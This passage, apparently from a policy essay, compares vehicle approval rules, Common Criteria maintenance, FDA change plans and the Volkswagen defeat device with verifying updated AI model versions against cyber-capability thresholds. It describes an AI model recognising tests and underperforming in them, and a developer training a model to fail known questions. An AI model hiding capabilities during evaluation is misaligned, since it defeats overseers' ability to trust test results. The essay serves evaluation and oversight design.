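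Regulators are still working out how much software the software identification numbers should cover. Amendments to UN Regulation No. 156 became binding on June 4, 2026, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) would add provisions on these numbers to a dozen other vehicle regulations. At a meeting recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026), the carmakers' association OICA doubted that this would add much and warned that it might create circular references between the regulations.

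### Common Criteria certificates

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A licensed laboratory examines the product and a national certification body issues the certificate. The certificate covers a named version in a described configuration, so a later version needs its own decision.

The developer starts that process with an impact analysis report, which describes each change and its effect on the earlier evaluation. If the certification body agrees that the changes are minor, it extends the certificate's coverage to the new version, which is called maintenance. Major changes require a re-evaluation, which can reuse some of the old evidence and leads to a new certificate. Either way, the original certificate still describes the original version. The Indian Common Criteria Certification Scheme's *Assurance Continuity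 Guidance* (2024) presents maintenance as a way to avoid detailed and costly re-evaluation. Common Criteria's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) also mentions speed, since customers should be able to get certified products in good time.

Because many small changes can add up to a large one, Japan's certification body, IPA, tells developers who use maintenance repeatedly to check the total change since the originally certified version as well as the latest change. It seems uncertain whether the EU's Code of Practice offers this protection, so a series of "similarly safe" versions might drift across a threshold. IPA also excludes from maintenance new products and functions derived from the certified product, so a derivative of Model X could not qualify as a maintained version of it.

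IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance* says that maintenance does not postpone the expiry date. This is sensible even for a product whose code never changes, because attackers keep finding new methods. Scaffolds improve too, so a "below" finding about Model X should have an expiry date, but an "above" finding doesn't need one.

Secura's *Common Criteria for Software and Embedded Products* says that under the worldwide arrangement, states recognise each other's security certificates only up to EAL2, the second of seven levels of assurance. Some groups of states have agreed to go further among themselves. Governments seem more willing to rely on foreign laboratories for a basic examination than for a deep one. A finding that Model X can't break into a defended network would need a deep examination, so it would probably be among the hardest for a rival state to accept on trust.

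### Changes that the FDA authorises in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices ask for permission before they make a change, using a predetermined change control plan that the agency reviews as part of the application to sell the device (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024). The plan describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from August 2025.

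For example, the plan for software that looks for strokes in brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. The manufacturer could release the retrained version under the existing authorisation if it finds at least 95% of the strokes in a test set kept out of training. Teaching the software to look for tumours would be outside the plan and would normally require a new application.

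The FDA decides what the plan allows, but the manufacturer judges whether each change fits and runs the tests, so the manufacturer has a great deal of discretion after authorisation. US law limits the drift that could result. Many devices reach the market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has changed under a plan, the new device must be compared with the version the FDA cleared or approved before those changes. This stops manufacturers from using each modified version as the starting point for the next device.

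### Volkswagen's emissions software

The same version of a product can behave differently in testing and in use. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised emissions tests. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the full emissions controls on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, reports that nearly half a million US vehicles were affected.

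The EPA's violation notice to Volkswagen, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists some of the clues the software used to detect an emissions test: steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. A car in the laboratory and a car on the road could run identical files and differ only in their inputs, so comparing file digests would not have revealed the deception. It came to light after researchers at West Virginia University raised questions about the cars' emissions in actual use, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

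An AI model might also learn in training to recognise tests and behave differently in them, without its developer writing any code for this. This mainly undermines "below" findings, because a model may have a capability despite failing the test for it, even if its weights digest exactly matches that of the live service.

After the Volkswagen case, the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests to find software like Volkswagen's, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. The inspectors of Model X could similarly include tasks that look like ordinary customers' work in their tests, and fine-tune a copy on hacking tasks to see whether a hidden ability appears. A car's emissions can be measured wherever it drives, but observing Model X in ordinary use would not be enough, because customers may never ask it to attack a network while the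 inspectors are looking.

### When the developer does not want the finding

A carmaker needs approval to sell cars, so it supplies the vehicles and pays for tests. It also has a reason to report changes, because it could lose the approval if an authority discovers one it concealed. The developer of Model X would have the same reasons to cooperate only if the agreement made a "below" finding a condition of deployment. If it can deploy without that finding, it gains little by reporting an update.

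With an "above" finding the incentives reverse, because the developer would like every change to end it. The closest match in the vehicle agreement is the procedure for cars that don't conform, which relies on the country that issued the approval to correct the fault. In the Model X dispute, this would put the developer's home state in charge. Other states could ban sales on their own territory, which works reasonably well against a dangerous car but would work much less well against a model that someone abroad can use to attack their networks.

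For the same reason, rival states probably wouldn't let the home state alone decide which changes are minor. They could give the decision to a joint panel with a short deadline, and treat a change as major if the panel misses the deadline. Delay would then count against the developer, which has the information the panel needs. The inspecting state could abuse this rule by telling its panel members to stall, so a neutral member should have the deciding vote.

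### When nobody can predict the effect of a change

An impact analysis works if engineers can trace a change to the functions it affects, as they often can with a car's steering software or a firewall's login page. Retraining an AI model could change nearly every weight, and nobody can tell from the new weights which abilities the model has gained. The developer's written analysis might be enough for a repacked file or a stricter filter, but new weights need to be tested.

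The FDA's approach handles this better because the manufacturer doesn't have to predict the result exactly, only meet a standard that it and the FDA set beforehand. But the maker of a stroke detector knows what to measure because the device has one intended use, whereas a general-purpose model may gain abilities that no plan mentions. A plan for Model X could therefore keep only a particular finding valid, such as the one on cyberattack, and inspectors would learn nothing about the model's biology abilities from a pass.

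Suppose Model X was below a cyber threshold of 60. Its plan might look like this:

| Planned change | Condition for release |
|---|---|
| Same weights on different servers | The digest matches, and the limits on tokens and attempts stay the same |
| Weights stored at 8 bits | The inspectors get an identical file when they run the agreed conversion tool |
| A token limit up to twice as high | The model scores 54 or less on a new cyber test at the higher limit |
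| More post-training, up to an agreed amount of computation | The model scores 54 or less on a new cyber test, even after the inspectors remove its refusals |
| Anything else | The inspectors carry out a full evaluation |

The pass mark is below 60 because test scores vary by chance. Assume that the measured score is normally distributed around the true one with a standard deviation of 2 points. A version whose true score is exactly 60 then has a 2.3% chance of scoring 56 or less. That may seem acceptable for a single test. But if the developer submits 20 such versions in a year and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one slips through is

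1 − (1 − 0.023)²⁰ ≈ 37%.

With a pass mark of 54, each version has only a 0.13% chance of wrongly passing, and the chance that at least one does so in a year falls to about 2.7%. A developer that updates its model often should therefore face a lower pass mark, or the inspectors should use longer tests, whose scores vary less. However, with a lower pass mark, more harmless versions will fail and need a full evaluation.

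In the FDA's system, the manufacturer runs the tests. For AI models, the inspectors would have to run them, using questions the developer has not seen, because a developer who knew the questions could train the model to answer them wrong. The inspectors should also count failed submissions, because each retry is another chance to pass by luck.

### When versions change faster than the procedure

Vehicle authorities can take three months to deal with a fault because the cars will still be on the road afterwards. DeepSeek released a new version under `deepseek-chat` about every two months, so the disputed version could be replaced before a three-month deadline passed. The agreement would need to set deadlines of days for access and testing, and the case should continue even if the disputed version is replaced.

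An advance plan saves time because the parties argue about the rules once, before any release is waiting. After that, a routine update needs only a digest comparison or a short test. The developer could still propose new types of change, but those would go through the slower procedure while the planned ones continued. The EU's Code and the US state laws leave more to the developer's judgement because they do not set a numerical test for each planned change.

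The parties would also need to check what the developer does between tests. Under the 1958 agreement, authorities review a manufacturer's production controls at least once every three years, and inspectors may pick vehicles at random for testing. Claude Opus 3 was on general sale for less than three years, so the equivalent for Model X would be to rerun a random sample of live replies every day.
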